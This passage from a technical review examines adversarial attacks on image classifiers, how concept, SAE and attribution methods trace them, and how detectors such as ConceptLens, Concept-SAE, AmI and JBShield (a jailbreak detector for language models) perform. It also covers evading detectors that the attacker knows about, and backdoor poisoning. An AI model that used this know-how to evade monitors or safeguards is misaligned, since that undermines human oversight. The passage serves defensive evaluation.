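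They paired each concept from the clean pictures with its closest match in the attacked ones, and counted it as changed if the two overlapped too little. C&W changed the fewest concepts in every network. In the fire truck example, every concept still had a match after C&W, but the rank correlation between the concepts' importance before and after the attack was only 0.6. That correlation is a very rough guide, because the paper's labels suggest there were only five concepts, and shuffling five items at random gives a correlation of at least 0.6 about 17.5% of the time.

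The counts also lack a baseline. NMF can find somewhat different patterns in different sets of pictures, so the patterns from two sets of clean fire truck pictures wouldn't match perfectly either. The comparison between attacks is therefore more reliable than the number of changes for any one attack.

### The directions an attack uses

Factorisation can also break down the attack itself. In a given layer, the attack's effect is the difference

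d = h(x + δ) − h(x)

where h gives the layer's activations. Mikriukov and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variance they account for. The table shows what share of a layer's directions accounts for 50% and 90% of the variance, as a range over the five networks.

| Attack | 50% of the variance | 90% of the variance |
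|---|---|---|
| BIM | 2.6–11.5% | 23.8–58.3% |
| PGD | 2.7–11.5% | 23.7–58.3% |
| C&W | 1.3–10.4% | 12.1–53.9% |
| Patch | 0.3–1.1% | 7.6–32.1% |

The lowest value, 0.3%, is about six of ResNet50's 2,048 directions and comes from the patch attack, which put a banana patch on every picture. For BIM, 36 to 59 directions account for half the variance in each network, so the percentages differ mainly because some layers are wider than others. Accounting for 90% of the variance takes a few hundred more directions.

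Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that an attack consists of a few meaningful directions. But activations can be just as concentrated in a few directions without an attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers in which 6 to 29 of 384 directions accounted for 95% of the variance.

#### Reproducing an attack with one direction

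The interpolation test is more informative because it measures what a direction does to the label. Mikriukov and colleagues used NMF to extract three directions from the differences and scaled each to length 1. For each direction m, they compared two ways of moving away from the clean activations:

h(x) + γd

h(x) + γ(d · m)m

The first adds the whole disturbance, and the second adds only the part along m. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the activations move from those of the clean picture towards those of the attacked one, and the rest of the network turns them into class probabilities.

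With BIM and PGD, the whole disturbance raised the target class's probability to almost 1. At least one of the three directions, and typically two, could also change the label alone, though more slowly. The third usually made the original class more likely. PCA directions had a similar but weaker effect.

Much of the disturbance is therefore not needed to produce the wrong label. However, the amount of movement, d · m, comes from a real attack on the same picture, so the test doesn't show that one fixed shift would work on every picture. An attacker who can change only pixels may also be unable to produce a shift along m alone.

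#### What discarding negative values may hide

NMF can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers first set every negative entry of d to zero. These entries represent channels that the attack made less active. Suppose an attack on an image of a fire truck raises a "taxi" channel by 3 and lowers a "ladder" channel by 4. The input to NMF is then (3, 0) instead of (3, −4), which keeps only 36% of the squared length. NMF therefore finds no separate direction for the decrease in "ladder", even though it may have been essential to the attack. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that this loss could explain why the third direction favours the original class.

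It could also exaggerate their finding that the directions depend on the target class and hardly at all on the starting class or the method. They compared the 63 directions from all gradient attacks on ResNet50 that aimed at "taxi" (three for each combination of seven starting classes and three methods). Two groups of about 20 similar directions stood out, and both included directions from attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit. There are 21 such combinations, so each group may contain one direction from almost every combination. Other targets and networks also produced at least one large group. Patch attacks on individual class pairs gave the most distinct directions.

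Suppose that each class has its own channel, with taxi at (1, 0, 0), fire truck at (0, 1, 0) and horse at (0, 0, 1). The most direct route to taxi is (1, −1, 0) from fire truck and (1, 0, −1) from horse, and these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Setting the negative entries to zero turns both into (1, 0, 0), which raises their similarity to 1. The attacks do share a part that depends on the target, but the method may have removed the part that depends on the starting class.

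The comparison also keeps the target fixed, so it doesn't show how much the directions for "taxi" differ from those for "banana". The interpolation test does suggest that they differ, since the directions from attacks aimed at "banana" raised that class's probability.

### Why some concepts change and others don't

Stevinson and colleagues offer a theory of why attacks take these directions. As in a CBM with a linear last step, the shortest way from class s to class t is along w_t − w_s, the difference between the two classes' weights. The score of any other class j then changes in proportion to

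w_j · (w_t − w_s)

A layer with two units might represent truck as (1, 0), car as (0, 1), ship as (0.6, 0.8) and horse as (0.8, −0.6). Moving from truck to car, along (−1, 1), would then raise the score for ship by 0.2 and lower the one for horse by 1.4. In one reported attack, turning a truck into a car had the same side effects on ship and horse.

Tests of the prediction used vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer inserted before the classification step. With ten classes and a layer of only two units, the predicted and actual side effects had a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the classes overlapped less and the correlation fell to 0.16. With 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100 units.

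Stevinson and colleagues attribute the side effects to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks work by changing many features whose only relation to the target is this overlap. If that is right, some of the concepts an attack changes will have nothing to do with the wrong class.

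The formula also applies to concepts. If a linear probe measures a concept along the direction v, the attack changes the concept's score in proportion to v · (w_t − w_s). The score should therefore change if and only if the two classes differ in that concept.

Preliminary experiments with linear probes on CLIP-based classifiers fit this prediction. The experimenters labelled images of fruit and vegetables with simple concepts and trained a separate probe for each concept in each layer. When an iterated FGSM attack changed the classification from lemon to tomato, "ovaloid" disappeared from the last layer and "sphere" appeared. When it changed lemon to banana, "yellow" stayed the same in every layer they showed.

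The score for "sphere" stayed the same in layers 0 and 6 and changed only in later layers. But the probes detected this concept better in later layers even without an attack, so an early probe might miss a change. "Yellow" was readable throughout, but lemons and bananas are both yellow, so the attack may not have needed to change that concept. A better test would track "yellow" while an attack makes the network classify a lemon as a tomato. These results come from individual pictures, and the experimenters weren't confident that their probes measured the intended concepts.

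### Traces in sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can use SAEs to look for changes that no one thought to label. In an exploratory experiment, Stevinson and colleagues took 10,000 images that a CLIP model had classified correctly and attacked them with ε = 0.02 until the model misclassified every one. They then replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction.

| Layer replaced | Clean pictures labelled correctly | Attacked pictures labelled correctly |
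|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 11% |

The later layers received only what the SAE's features could express, and the attack still worked in 89% to 99% of cases, so the features must carry the changes that cause the wrong label. Saiyed and colleagues found that SAEs weakened jailbreaks of language models, but here they gave little protection. The SAE in layer 11 partly restored the correct labels, but it also caused 14% of the clean pictures to be misclassified.

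*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) studied three attack methods meant to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, describe a picture wrongly. For each method, the researchers picked the 256 features, out of 32,768, whose activity increased most on attacked pictures. In the first block of the model's vision component, the three methods shared many of these features. In deeper layers, the two newer methods, which have similar designs, still shared most of their features, but the oldest method shared fewer and fewer with them.

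The early SAE features probably respond to fine texture in the perturbation, as the paper suggests, while the CLIP probes tested for the shape of a fruit. That would explain why the probes showed no early change even though the SAE features did. An attack can change activations in the first layers long before anything there resembles the target class. The researchers chose these SAE features because they react to attacks, and didn't name them, so the features could be used in a detector but wouldn't help explain the wrong label.

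The SAE's reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked pictures. An attack can therefore change which features are active without making the activations much harder for the SAE to reconstruct.

### Which attacks leave the largest trace

Among the attacks Mikriukov and colleagues compared, BIM and PGD had the largest effect in deep layers and C&W had the smallest. The adversarial patch is easy to find for a different reason, since it is visible in the image and forms a separate concept.

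The difference between PGD and C&W probably comes more from when they stop than from how they search. PGD usually keeps raising the target's score after the label has changed, while C&W also tries to keep the change to the input small. In the interpolation test, C&W left the target's probability well below 1, and extending the same disturbance beyond γ = 1 raised it further. Stopping PGD as soon as the label changed might leave a similarly small trace.

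The choice of classes should matter too. If a picture is already close to the boundary between two labels, a small shift inside the network is enough to change its label, and if the two classes share most of their attributes, few named concepts have to change. The attacks hardest to detect from concepts are therefore probably those that make the smallest possible change and switch the label from one bird species to a very similar one.

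## Tests of concepts as detectors of attacks

Attacks that change the label a network gives an input often also change the concepts it detects there, so a monitor could check the concepts for every input and flag the input when they look wrong. There are at least three ways to decide what counts as wrong.

A *class check* compares a picture's concepts with those of ordinary pictures that received the same label. If a network labels a picture "zebra" but the picture's concepts don't include stripes, something is probably wrong. An *uncertainty check* looks for concept scores that are neither clearly high nor clearly low. An *outside check* compares the label or the concepts with a source that the attack didn't target, such as a person or a second model.

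A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can't detect an attack by checking whether its label agrees with its concepts, because it computes the label y = f(c) from its own concept list c. If an attack changes c to c′, the label becomes f(c′), which still agrees with the concepts. The check needs a source outside the bottleneck, such as a second model that predicts the concepts from the image. Even then, the two sources aren't fully independent, because attacks often transfer between models.

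A CBM could support the other two checks. In the earlier model with three concepts, the smallest attack moved a blue jay's scores from (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) to about (0.25, 0.48, 0.17), where the label changes to "Clark's nutcracker". A crest score of 0.48 is high for a nutcracker, so a class check might catch it. For the uncertainty check, the usual measure is the entropy of each score s,

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

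which is 1 when s is 0.5 and 0 when s is 0 or 1. The attack raises the average entropy of the three scores from 0.64 to 0.82. But if the attacker keeps going until the scores reach (0.02, 0.05, 0.05), the average falls to 0.24, well below that of the clean picture. Those scores would also look normal for a nutcracker, so the stronger attack would pass both checks.

None of the tests below used a CBM, so they don't show how well these checks would work on one.

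### The TCAV alert

In an appendix to their TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues ran a simple test of whether TCAV scores can reveal an attack. They used a single targeted FGSM step to make a network classify two kinds of picture as zebras: essentially random noise, and pictures of something else with changes too small to see. The concept "striped" has a high TCAV score for real zebras, but the attacked pictures produced a visibly different distribution of scores.

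One suggestion is to keep a dictionary of concepts with the usual distribution of TCAV scores for each class. An alert would go off when the scores of suspicious images don't fit the distribution for their label. The researchers who suggested this caution that it may not be enough to build a defence on.

The experiment has no detection rate, false alarm rate or rival detector, so it can't show whether "striped" is more useful than the raw activations from which TCAV computes it. The alert is also hard to use in practice because computing a TCAV score takes a whole batch of suspicious pictures. A single picture gives only the sensitivity S, which doesn't show whether the picture has stripes. In a network that is linear after the chosen layer, S is the same for every picture, so the alert can never go off. Measuring how far the activations lie along the "striped" direction would be a more direct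 test.

### A forerunner with attribution maps

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, tested a class check much more fully, using attribution maps instead of concepts. For each digit from 0 to 9, they collected the gradient maps of training pictures that the classifier had given that label. They then trained an autoencoder for each digit, a network that compressed each map from 784 values to 64 and tried to restore it. The autoencoder learned to restore ordinary maps well, so a large error suggests that a map is unusual for its label. This method needs no attacked pictures for training.

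Ko and Lim attacked all 70,000 pictures in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and kept those whose predicted label changed. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked picture gets a higher alarm score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With ε = 0.1, the average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM, 0.994 for PGD and 0.994 for MIM, a multi-step attack that builds up momentum.

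They also compared their detector's accuracy with published figures for four others. It came first against PGD and second against FGSM at all three budgets. One of the four, LID, uses the network's activations. At ε = 0.1, it reached about 80% against FGSM and 81% against PGD, compared with 92% and 98% for the maps. This is only weak evidence that explanations work better than activations, because the figures for the other detectors came from a different paper and some were for BIM instead of PGD.

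Digits are also an easy case. Ghorbani and colleagues found that even random noise changes most of the highest-ranked pixels in photographs, which would make it harder to learn what a normal map looks like.

### ConceptLens and the outside check

ConceptLens, the system that Chang and colleagues also use to find poisoned training data, performs an outside check. It takes the label that the attacked classifier produced, inserts it into the sentence "this is an image of …", and gives the sentence and the picture to ALBEF, a separate model trained on 14.1 million pictures with text. ConceptLens then extracts three kinds of feature:

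- how similar ALBEF's representations of the picture and the sentence are
- how confidently ALBEF can fill in a word of the sentence when that word is hidden
- which regions of the picture ALBEF links to each word

A detector trained only on clean pictures decides whether these features are unusual. With z for the list of features, μ for their average on clean pictures and Σ for their covariance, it measures

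D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This distance accounts for how features vary together. If two features normally rise and fall together, a picture with one high and the other low gets a large D even if each value is common on its own.

Chang and colleagues tested six attacks on a classifier for the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that each detector caught. JSMA and the pixel attack change only a few pixels.

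| Attack | ConceptLens | DNN-GP | NIC | LID | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 54% | 7% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 93% | 100% | 83% | 65% | 6.5% |
| C&W | 66% | 100% | 95% | 0% | 23% |
| DeepFool | 52.5% | 99.8% | 92% | 83% | 5% |
| JSMA | 96.5% | 99.9% | – | 85% | 6% |
| Three pixels | 90% | 92.5% | – | 74% | 5% |

ConceptLens detected every image attacked with FGSM or PGD at larger perturbation budgets. A sixth detector, based on Z-scores, did little better than chance on most attacks.

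NIC and LID both use the attacked network's activations. ConceptLens beat them on FGSM, on PGD at this budget and on the attacks that change few pixels, but NIC did better on C&W, and both did better on DeepFool. However, ConceptLens wrongly flagged 0.5% to 1.5% of clean pictures, while DNN-GP flagged 1% to 4% and NIC about 10%. (For DeepFool, the paper lists NIC's false alarm rate as 94.9%, which is probably a mistake.) ConceptLens might have caught more C&W attacks if it had been allowed as many false alarms as NIC, so the test doesn't show whether concepts detect attacks better than activations do.

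DNN-GP had or tied for the highest detection rate on every attack. It relies on an encoder and decoder trained on the classifier's full training set, whereas ConceptLens trains only its final detector on that data.

#### Why small changes are harder to catch

The low scores for C&W and DeepFool are surprising. If an attack makes the classifier label an aeroplane "bird", ALBEF should detect the mismatch however small the change to the image is. A smaller change should even make detection easier, because the image ALBEF receives is less distorted.

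One possible reason is that DeepFool tends to move a picture into the nearest rival class. If the label changes from cat to dog, the picture may be too small for ALBEF to distinguish the right label from the wrong one. Another possible reason is that ConceptLens partly detects the perturbation itself. FGSM and PGD may add enough noise to disturb ALBEF and make the features unusual even with the correct label. Testing ConceptLens on clean pictures with wrong labels, and on attacked pictures with their original labels, would separate these explanations.

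Another experiment suggests that detection works better when the detector and the target rely on different models. Chang and colleagues attacked models that combine images and text, using PGD to alter only the images. ConceptLens detected 95% of the attacks on CLIP. It relies on ALBEF, and when the targets were versions of ALBEF, it detected 81% of attacks on one task and 71% on another. The tasks also differed from the one used with CLIP, so shared weaknesses may not be the only cause of the lower rates.

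ConceptLens never looks inside the attacked classifier. Its success therefore doesn't show that the classifier's own concepts can reveal an attack.

### Concept-SAE and the uncertainty check

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks make a network's concepts uncertain. Concept-SAE adds features with fixed meanings, such as "beard", to an ordinary SAE and trains them on labels from a vision-language model and outlines from a segmentation model. Each concept gets a score between 0 and 1. The detector computes the entropy of these scores in one layer and raises an alarm if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

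The test used FGSM on two networks, with a gender classification task on the CelebA photographs of faces and 1,000 object classes from ImageNet.

| Data | Network | AUC of Concept-SAE | Best AUC of six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Vision transformer | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 0.948 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.869 | 0.828 |

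None of the six detectors used for comparison was a classifier trained on the raw activations of the same layer, so the results don't show that using concepts improved detection over using the activations directly.

The paper's averages also make the method look less reliable than the AUC does. Ding and colleagues write that attacks consistently raise the entropy, but on ImageNet attacks lowered it in two of the transformer's layers, from 0.225 to 0.171 in layer 0 and from 0.210 to 0.170 in layer 2. A detector that flags high entropy in those layers would tend to flag the clean pictures. Elsewhere, they attribute such a fall to excessive confidence in a few concepts.

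For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the detector used layer 9, where attacks raised the average entropy only from 0.185 to 0.186. Clean pictures that the network misclassified averaged 0.191, so ordinary mistakes looked more suspicious than attacks. Such a small rise is hard to reconcile with the layer's AUC of 0.869. If the entropies of clean and attacked pictures followed normal distributions of equal width, that AUC would require their averages to be about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The paper's standard deviations, which are below 0.001, could allow such a gap. But if they measured the spread between pictures, the transformer's rise of 0.015 on ImageNet would separate clean from attacked pictures almost perfectly, and its AUC would be close to 1 instead of 0.948. The averages and the AUC may come from attacks of different strengths.

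It is also unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. In a separate experiment with FGSM, the CelebA transformer still labelled 70% of the attacked pictures correctly. If the detection test used similar pictures, its best result comes mostly from detecting perturbations that didn't change the label. Detecting them could be useful, but it isn't evidence that uncertain concepts accompany wrong labels.

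The evaluation is also weak because it tests only FGSM and doesn't state the budget. A single FGSM step may leave the concepts halfway between two classes, while PGD could push them far enough to look certain again.

### Harmful prompts in language models

Detectors for language models can look for concepts associated with attacks. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use a "toxic" concept, meant to capture harmful content, and a "jailbreak" concept, meant to capture whatever makes the model comply with a harmful request. They argue that a jailbreak activates both concepts, while a plain harmful request activates only the toxic one and is refused.

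JBShield finds these concepts from 30 benign prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks:

1. Record the activations e(x) of each prompt's last token.
2. Pair harmful prompts with benign ones at random, subtract their activations, and extract the main direction v_t of the differences. This is the toxic concept.
3. Do the same with jailbreaks and harmful prompts to obtain the jailbreak concept, v_j.
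4. For a new prompt x, compute the cosine similarities

s_t = cos(e(x) − e_benign, v_t)

s_j = cos(e(x) − e_harmful, v_j)

where e_benign and e_harmful are the average activations of the benign and harmful prompts. The detector raises an alarm if both similarities reach their thresholds. It may use a different layer for each concept.

The method names a direction by finding the words in the model's vocabulary that match it best. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction for plain harmful prompts matches "caution" and "warning", and the jailbreak direction for one attack matches "yes" and "sure". For an attack called Puzzler, the jailbreak direction's best matches include "bekan" and "plaat", so that direction may separate the prompts without being a concept a person can name.

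The tests covered nine jailbreak methods on five language models. JBShield averaged 0.95 for accuracy and 0.94 for F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The next best detector, Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, averaged 0.62 for accuracy and 0.75 for F1.

The gap in accuracy between JBShield and its rivals may be partly an artefact of how accuracy is defined. Some rivals score 0.00, but in a test with equal numbers of benign prompts and jailbreaks, a detector that never raises an alarm would score 0.50. For the rivals, "accuracy" therefore probably means the share of jailbreaks caught. It's not clear that JBShield's figures always use the same definition.

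The averages also hide some high false alarm rates. On Mistral-7B, JBShield had an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.86 for jailbreaks collected from social media. With equal numbers of benign prompts and jailbreaks, these figures imply that JBShield flagged about a tenth of the benign prompts if accuracy means the share of jailbreaks caught. If accuracy instead means the share of all prompts judged correctly, it flagged at least a fifth.

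A harder test used 850 jailbreak-style prompts in which a harmless request replaced the harmful one. JBShield wrongly flagged 692 of them on Mistral-7B and 686 on Vicuna-13B, but only 23 to 79 on the other three models. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, the "toxic" direction seems to respond to the elaborate role-play in these prompts as well as to harmful content. The benign prompts used to find the direction were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful prompts in more than harmfulness. TCAV has the same problem when the pictures without a concept also lack some other feature.

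#### A fair comparison with raw activations

JBShield's concepts are directions in the raw activations, so the natural baseline is a single classifier trained on the same activations and prompts. None of the five detectors in the comparison was such a classifier. *NeuroBreak* (2025) describes one for harmful prompts, trained on 3,600 examples, with accuracy ranging from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones. The later figure is close to JBShield's average, but the models, prompts and amounts of training data weren't matched, so these results don't show which method is better.

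SAE features are easier to compare with activations because both can use the same classifier. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trains logistic regression on about 1,000 selected SAE features and on the raw activations, and tunes the regularization strength separately for each. The best setting for the features was 100 times the best setting for the activations, so a single shared setting could favour either side.

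### What a 5% false alarm rate means in use

Most of these tests use similar numbers of clean and attacked inputs, but attacks are usually rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. On a test with equal numbers of both, it is right 95% of the time. Now suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95.
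- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 4,995.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%. In general, if r is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

To make half of the alarms correct in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Whether 1.9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks every flagged input, they look at about 54 inputs for each attack they find, compared with 1,000 if they check every input. If an alarm blocks the user, nearly 5% of legitimate requests fail.

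The false alarm rate can matter more than the detection rate when attacks are rare. DNN-GP caught every C&W attack but flagged 4% of clean pictures, while ConceptLens caught 66% of the attacks and flagged 1.5% of clean pictures. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, 4.2% of ConceptLens's alarms would be correct, compared with 2.4% of DNN-GP's.

AUC can also make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it covers every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms. Concept-SAE's AUCs ranged from 0.869 to 0.974. If its scores for clean and attacked inputs followed normal distributions of equal width, then at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would catch about 7% of attacks with the lowest AUC and about 37% with the highest.

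The choice of threshold should therefore reflect how rare attacks are. JBShield's threshold maximises the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which weights a percentage point of each equally. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, an extra point of false alarms means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 inputs, while an extra point of detection catches only 0.01 more attacks. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses a classifier on SAE features of harmful and benign prompts, with a threshold set so that it flags at most 5% of benign validation prompts. This limits false alarms, but 5% would still be too many if attacks were rare.

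Showing that a detector has a very low false alarm rate takes a lot of clean data. Even zero false alarms on 3,000 clean inputs would show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Chang and colleagues describe a test with 500 clean pictures, but the percentages for ConceptLens are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 pictures better. Two false alarms in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

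Some evaluations leave out clean inputs. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, found this problem in the original test of AmI, an attack detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the units linked to features such as eyes and noses and flags an input if the prediction changes. In Ma and Ye's own test, with one setting adjusted, AmI caught all 1,320 successful attacks but also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 pictures that the network had labelled correctly.

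### Attacks that leave the label alone

These tests provide little evidence about concept-changing attacks, which leave the label unchanged. Ko and Lim removed every attack that didn't change the label. ConceptLens uses ALBEF to check whether the picture matches the label, and in a concept-changing attack it still does. Concept-SAE's test may have included pictures with unchanged labels, but the attack wasn't designed to change their concepts.

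A class check would catch some of these attacks. For example, if an attack adds "red breast" to the concept list for a blue jay, the list no longer fits the class. But the check would miss an attack on a knee X-ray that raises the bone spur score to a level common among patients with the same severity grade, because the list would still look normal for its label, even though it is wrong for this patient. An uncertainty check would also miss this attack if the attacker pushed the score far enough past its threshold.

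An outside check could work if it tested a separate statement for each concept, such as "this X-ray shows bone spurs". The outside model would have to recognise each concept reliably, and checking 112 concepts for every picture would increase false alarms. If each check had an independent false alarm rate of 1%, about two thirds of clean pictures would trigger at least one.

Tampering with the model or its data can also get past a class check. If someone has poisoned a CBM's training data with the CAT backdoor, the target class's records contain the trigger concepts, so a detector that learns from those records will treat the trigger as normal. Similarly, doctored TCAV examples change the direction labelled "striped" before anyone records the usual scores, so the alert is based on an incorrect concept dictionary from the start.

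## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

A detector can catch nearly every attack in a test and still be easy to get past if nobody designed those attacks to avoid it. An attacker who knows about the detector needs only one picture within the perturbation budget that both gets a wrong label and passes the check.

An ordinary detection test takes a few hundred adversarial pictures, usually found with standard attacks, and counts how many the detector catches. Even if it catches 99% of them, many other adversarial pictures may get past it, because the standard attacks were not designed to find pictures that evade the detector.

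### How much a check costs the attacker

Adding a check can only shrink the set of pictures that work for the attacker. How much it shrinks depends on how different the check is from the classifier. Suppose the check is a second model that has to agree with the first one's label. Near a given picture, both models behave roughly like linear functions. If fooling either one alone takes a pixel change of length r, and the directions in which they are easiest to fool form an angle θ, the shortest change that fools both has length

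r / cos(θ/2)

If θ is zero, the change that fools the first model also fools the second. To fool both at 90 degrees, the change has to be 1.41 times as long, and at 120 degrees twice as long. Fooling k models whose directions are all perpendicular takes a change of length √k · r, so nine such models require a change three times as long as one does. Independent checks therefore help more than similar ones, but the attacker still succeeds if the budget allows the longer change.

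### A detector built on facial features

People recognise a face by features such as the eyes and nose, and a small perturbation hardly alters these. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, reasoned that a network's answer to an attacked photograph must therefore depend on something else. Their face recognition detector, AmI, works in four steps:

1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and note which units change by more than the median for their layer.
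2. Copy the original nose onto other faces, and note which units change by no more than the median.
3. Keep the units that meet both conditions, and do the same for the mouth and each eye. This leaves fewer than 20 units per layer for each feature.
4. Make a second copy of the network that strengthens these units and weakens the others. Raise an alarm if the two copies name different people.

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 attacked pictures for each. AmI detected 94% on average, ranging from 85% for a patch shaped like glasses to 100% for one version of C&W, and wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean pictures. Feature squeezing, which compares the labels given to a picture and to a simplified copy of it, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23%.

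It is less clear that the facial features were responsible. Weakening the other units, without strengthening the selected ones, still caught 71% to 99% of attacks, depending on the kind. The weakening step also crops and stretches the activations of some layers, which might disrupt a perturbation whichever units are weakened. Tao and colleagues did not test a variant with randomly chosen units, which would have been the most direct check.

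#### Carlini's re-evaluation

The whole abstract of Carlini (2019), *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, is "No." Carlini tested untargeted attacks, in which any wrong name counts as a success. The original AmI paper stated no perturbation budget, so he used the one its authors gave him privately, 0.01, which is about a third of the usual size.

Carlini made the attacked pictures using only the original network, then checked whether AmI's second copy of the network gave the same wrong name. If it didn't, he tried again. He succeeded with every picture, after a median of 25 attempts, and so reported a detection rate of 0% for AmI.

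This is compatible with the 94% that Tao and colleagues reported. If every attempt has the same chance p of getting past the detector, a median of 25 attempts means that

(1 − p)²⁵ ≈ 0.5

so p is about 2.7%. AmI could therefore catch about 97% of individual attempts and still fail on every picture. Tao and colleagues measured how many attacked pictures AmI caught, while Carlini measured how often a persistent attacker finds one that it misses.

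Carlini's measure is the right one for an attacker who has a copy of the detector and can discard failures in private. An attacker who has to submit every attempt to a live system would typically set off about two dozen alarms before succeeding, which might be enough to identify them.

The result also doesn't show whether a targeted attack would work. Carlini's attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong name, but someone trying to unlock a particular person's phone needs it to give that person's name. His attack used the detector only to select successful pictures, so it was weaker than one designed against AmI. He expected such an attack to need far fewer attempts, but he didn't run one.

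#### The dispute over one setting

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) object in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that Carlini counted only pictures on which both copies gave the same wrong name. Carlini was testing whether an attacker can find a picture that passes, and a real attacker would discard the failures too. The objection would hold if he were estimating how many ordinary attacks AmI catches.

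Ma and colleagues also found that AmI, with its published settings, caught only 19% to 66% of the patch, glasses, FGSM and BIM attacks, compared with 85% to 98% in the original paper. They could reproduce the original figures only by lowering a setting called β from 60 to between 8 and 19, with a different value for nearly every attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose β this way.

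The setting controls how much AmI strengthens the selected units. It multiplies the value of each unit by

2.15 − e^(−u/β)

where u is the number of standard deviations by which the value exceeds the minimum. For u = 1, the factor is 1.17 when β is 60 and 1.33 when β is 5. With β at 5, AmI caught the few attacked pictures that had got past it at 60.

This doesn't refute Carlini, because the pictures had been selected to pass at the old setting. A fair test would let the attacker try again at the new, lower setting. Ma and Ye found that AmI flags most of the correctly labelled pictures at that lower setting.

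### Fooling a classifier and its attribution map together

An attribution map can expose an ordinary attack, because the attacked picture's map often looks very different from the clean picture's map. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an attacker can prevent this. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the explanation method, and tried to produce a particular wrong label while keeping the map similar to that of the clean picture.

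The attacks were run on 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using four kinds of map. They produced the chosen label in 96% to 100% of cases, compared with 100% for PGD attacks that ignored the map. Having to control the map as well as the label does not enlarge the search space, but on these networks that space still contained a solution for almost every picture.

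The maps also stayed close to the originals. For MASK, which searches for the parts of a picture that matter most to the prediction, the overlap between the clean and attacked maps was 0.21 after an ordinary attack on ResNet-50 and 0.65 after the two-goal attack. For RTS, which trains a separate network to draw the map, the overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.93. It rose less for gradient maps. On a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion, the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four methods.

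Zhang and colleagues treat a map as plausible if its overlap with the original picture's map is above 0.5, a threshold borrowed from object detection. Meeting this threshold is weaker evidence than passing an actual detector. For example, Ko and Lim's autoencoders check whether a map is normal for the predicted label, and a map that resembles the original picture's map may still be unusual for the new label.

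#### Adding a second detector

The same study did include one real detector, feature squeezing. The table shows the share of attacks on ResNet-50 that it caught. "Unaware" attacks were designed to manipulate the label and the map without accounting for the squeezing, while "aware" attacks were designed to account for it.

| Simplified copy | PGD | MASK, unaware | MASK, aware | RTS, unaware | RTS, aware |
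|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very coarse colours (2-bit) | 92% | 84% | 12% | 94% | 29% |
| Coarse colours (3-bit) | 73% | 89% | 36% | 88% | 14% |
| Local smoothing | 97% | 99% | 17% | 99% | 3% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52% | 75% | 52% | 75% | 29% |

Local smoothing appears to be an excellent detector only when the attacker doesn't take it into account. Requiring the attack to evade the detector as a third condition hardly affected the maps, whose overlap with the originals went from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS.

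However, one squeezing method, non-local smoothing, still caught about half of the detector-aware attacks on MASK. The table gives results for each squeezing method separately, and an attack that gets past one might not get past all four.

#### Defences against the two-goal attack

According to Zhang and colleagues, the vulnerability exists because the map only partly describes how the classifier reaches its label. They propose two defences.

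One defence is to use several kinds of explanation map at once. An attacked picture that produces a normal map with one method often fails to do so with another, because the methods use different information. This fits the geometric argument for independent checks. But these failures only show that an attacker who targets one method is likely to fail on the others. The combined methods still need a test against an attacker who targets all of them.

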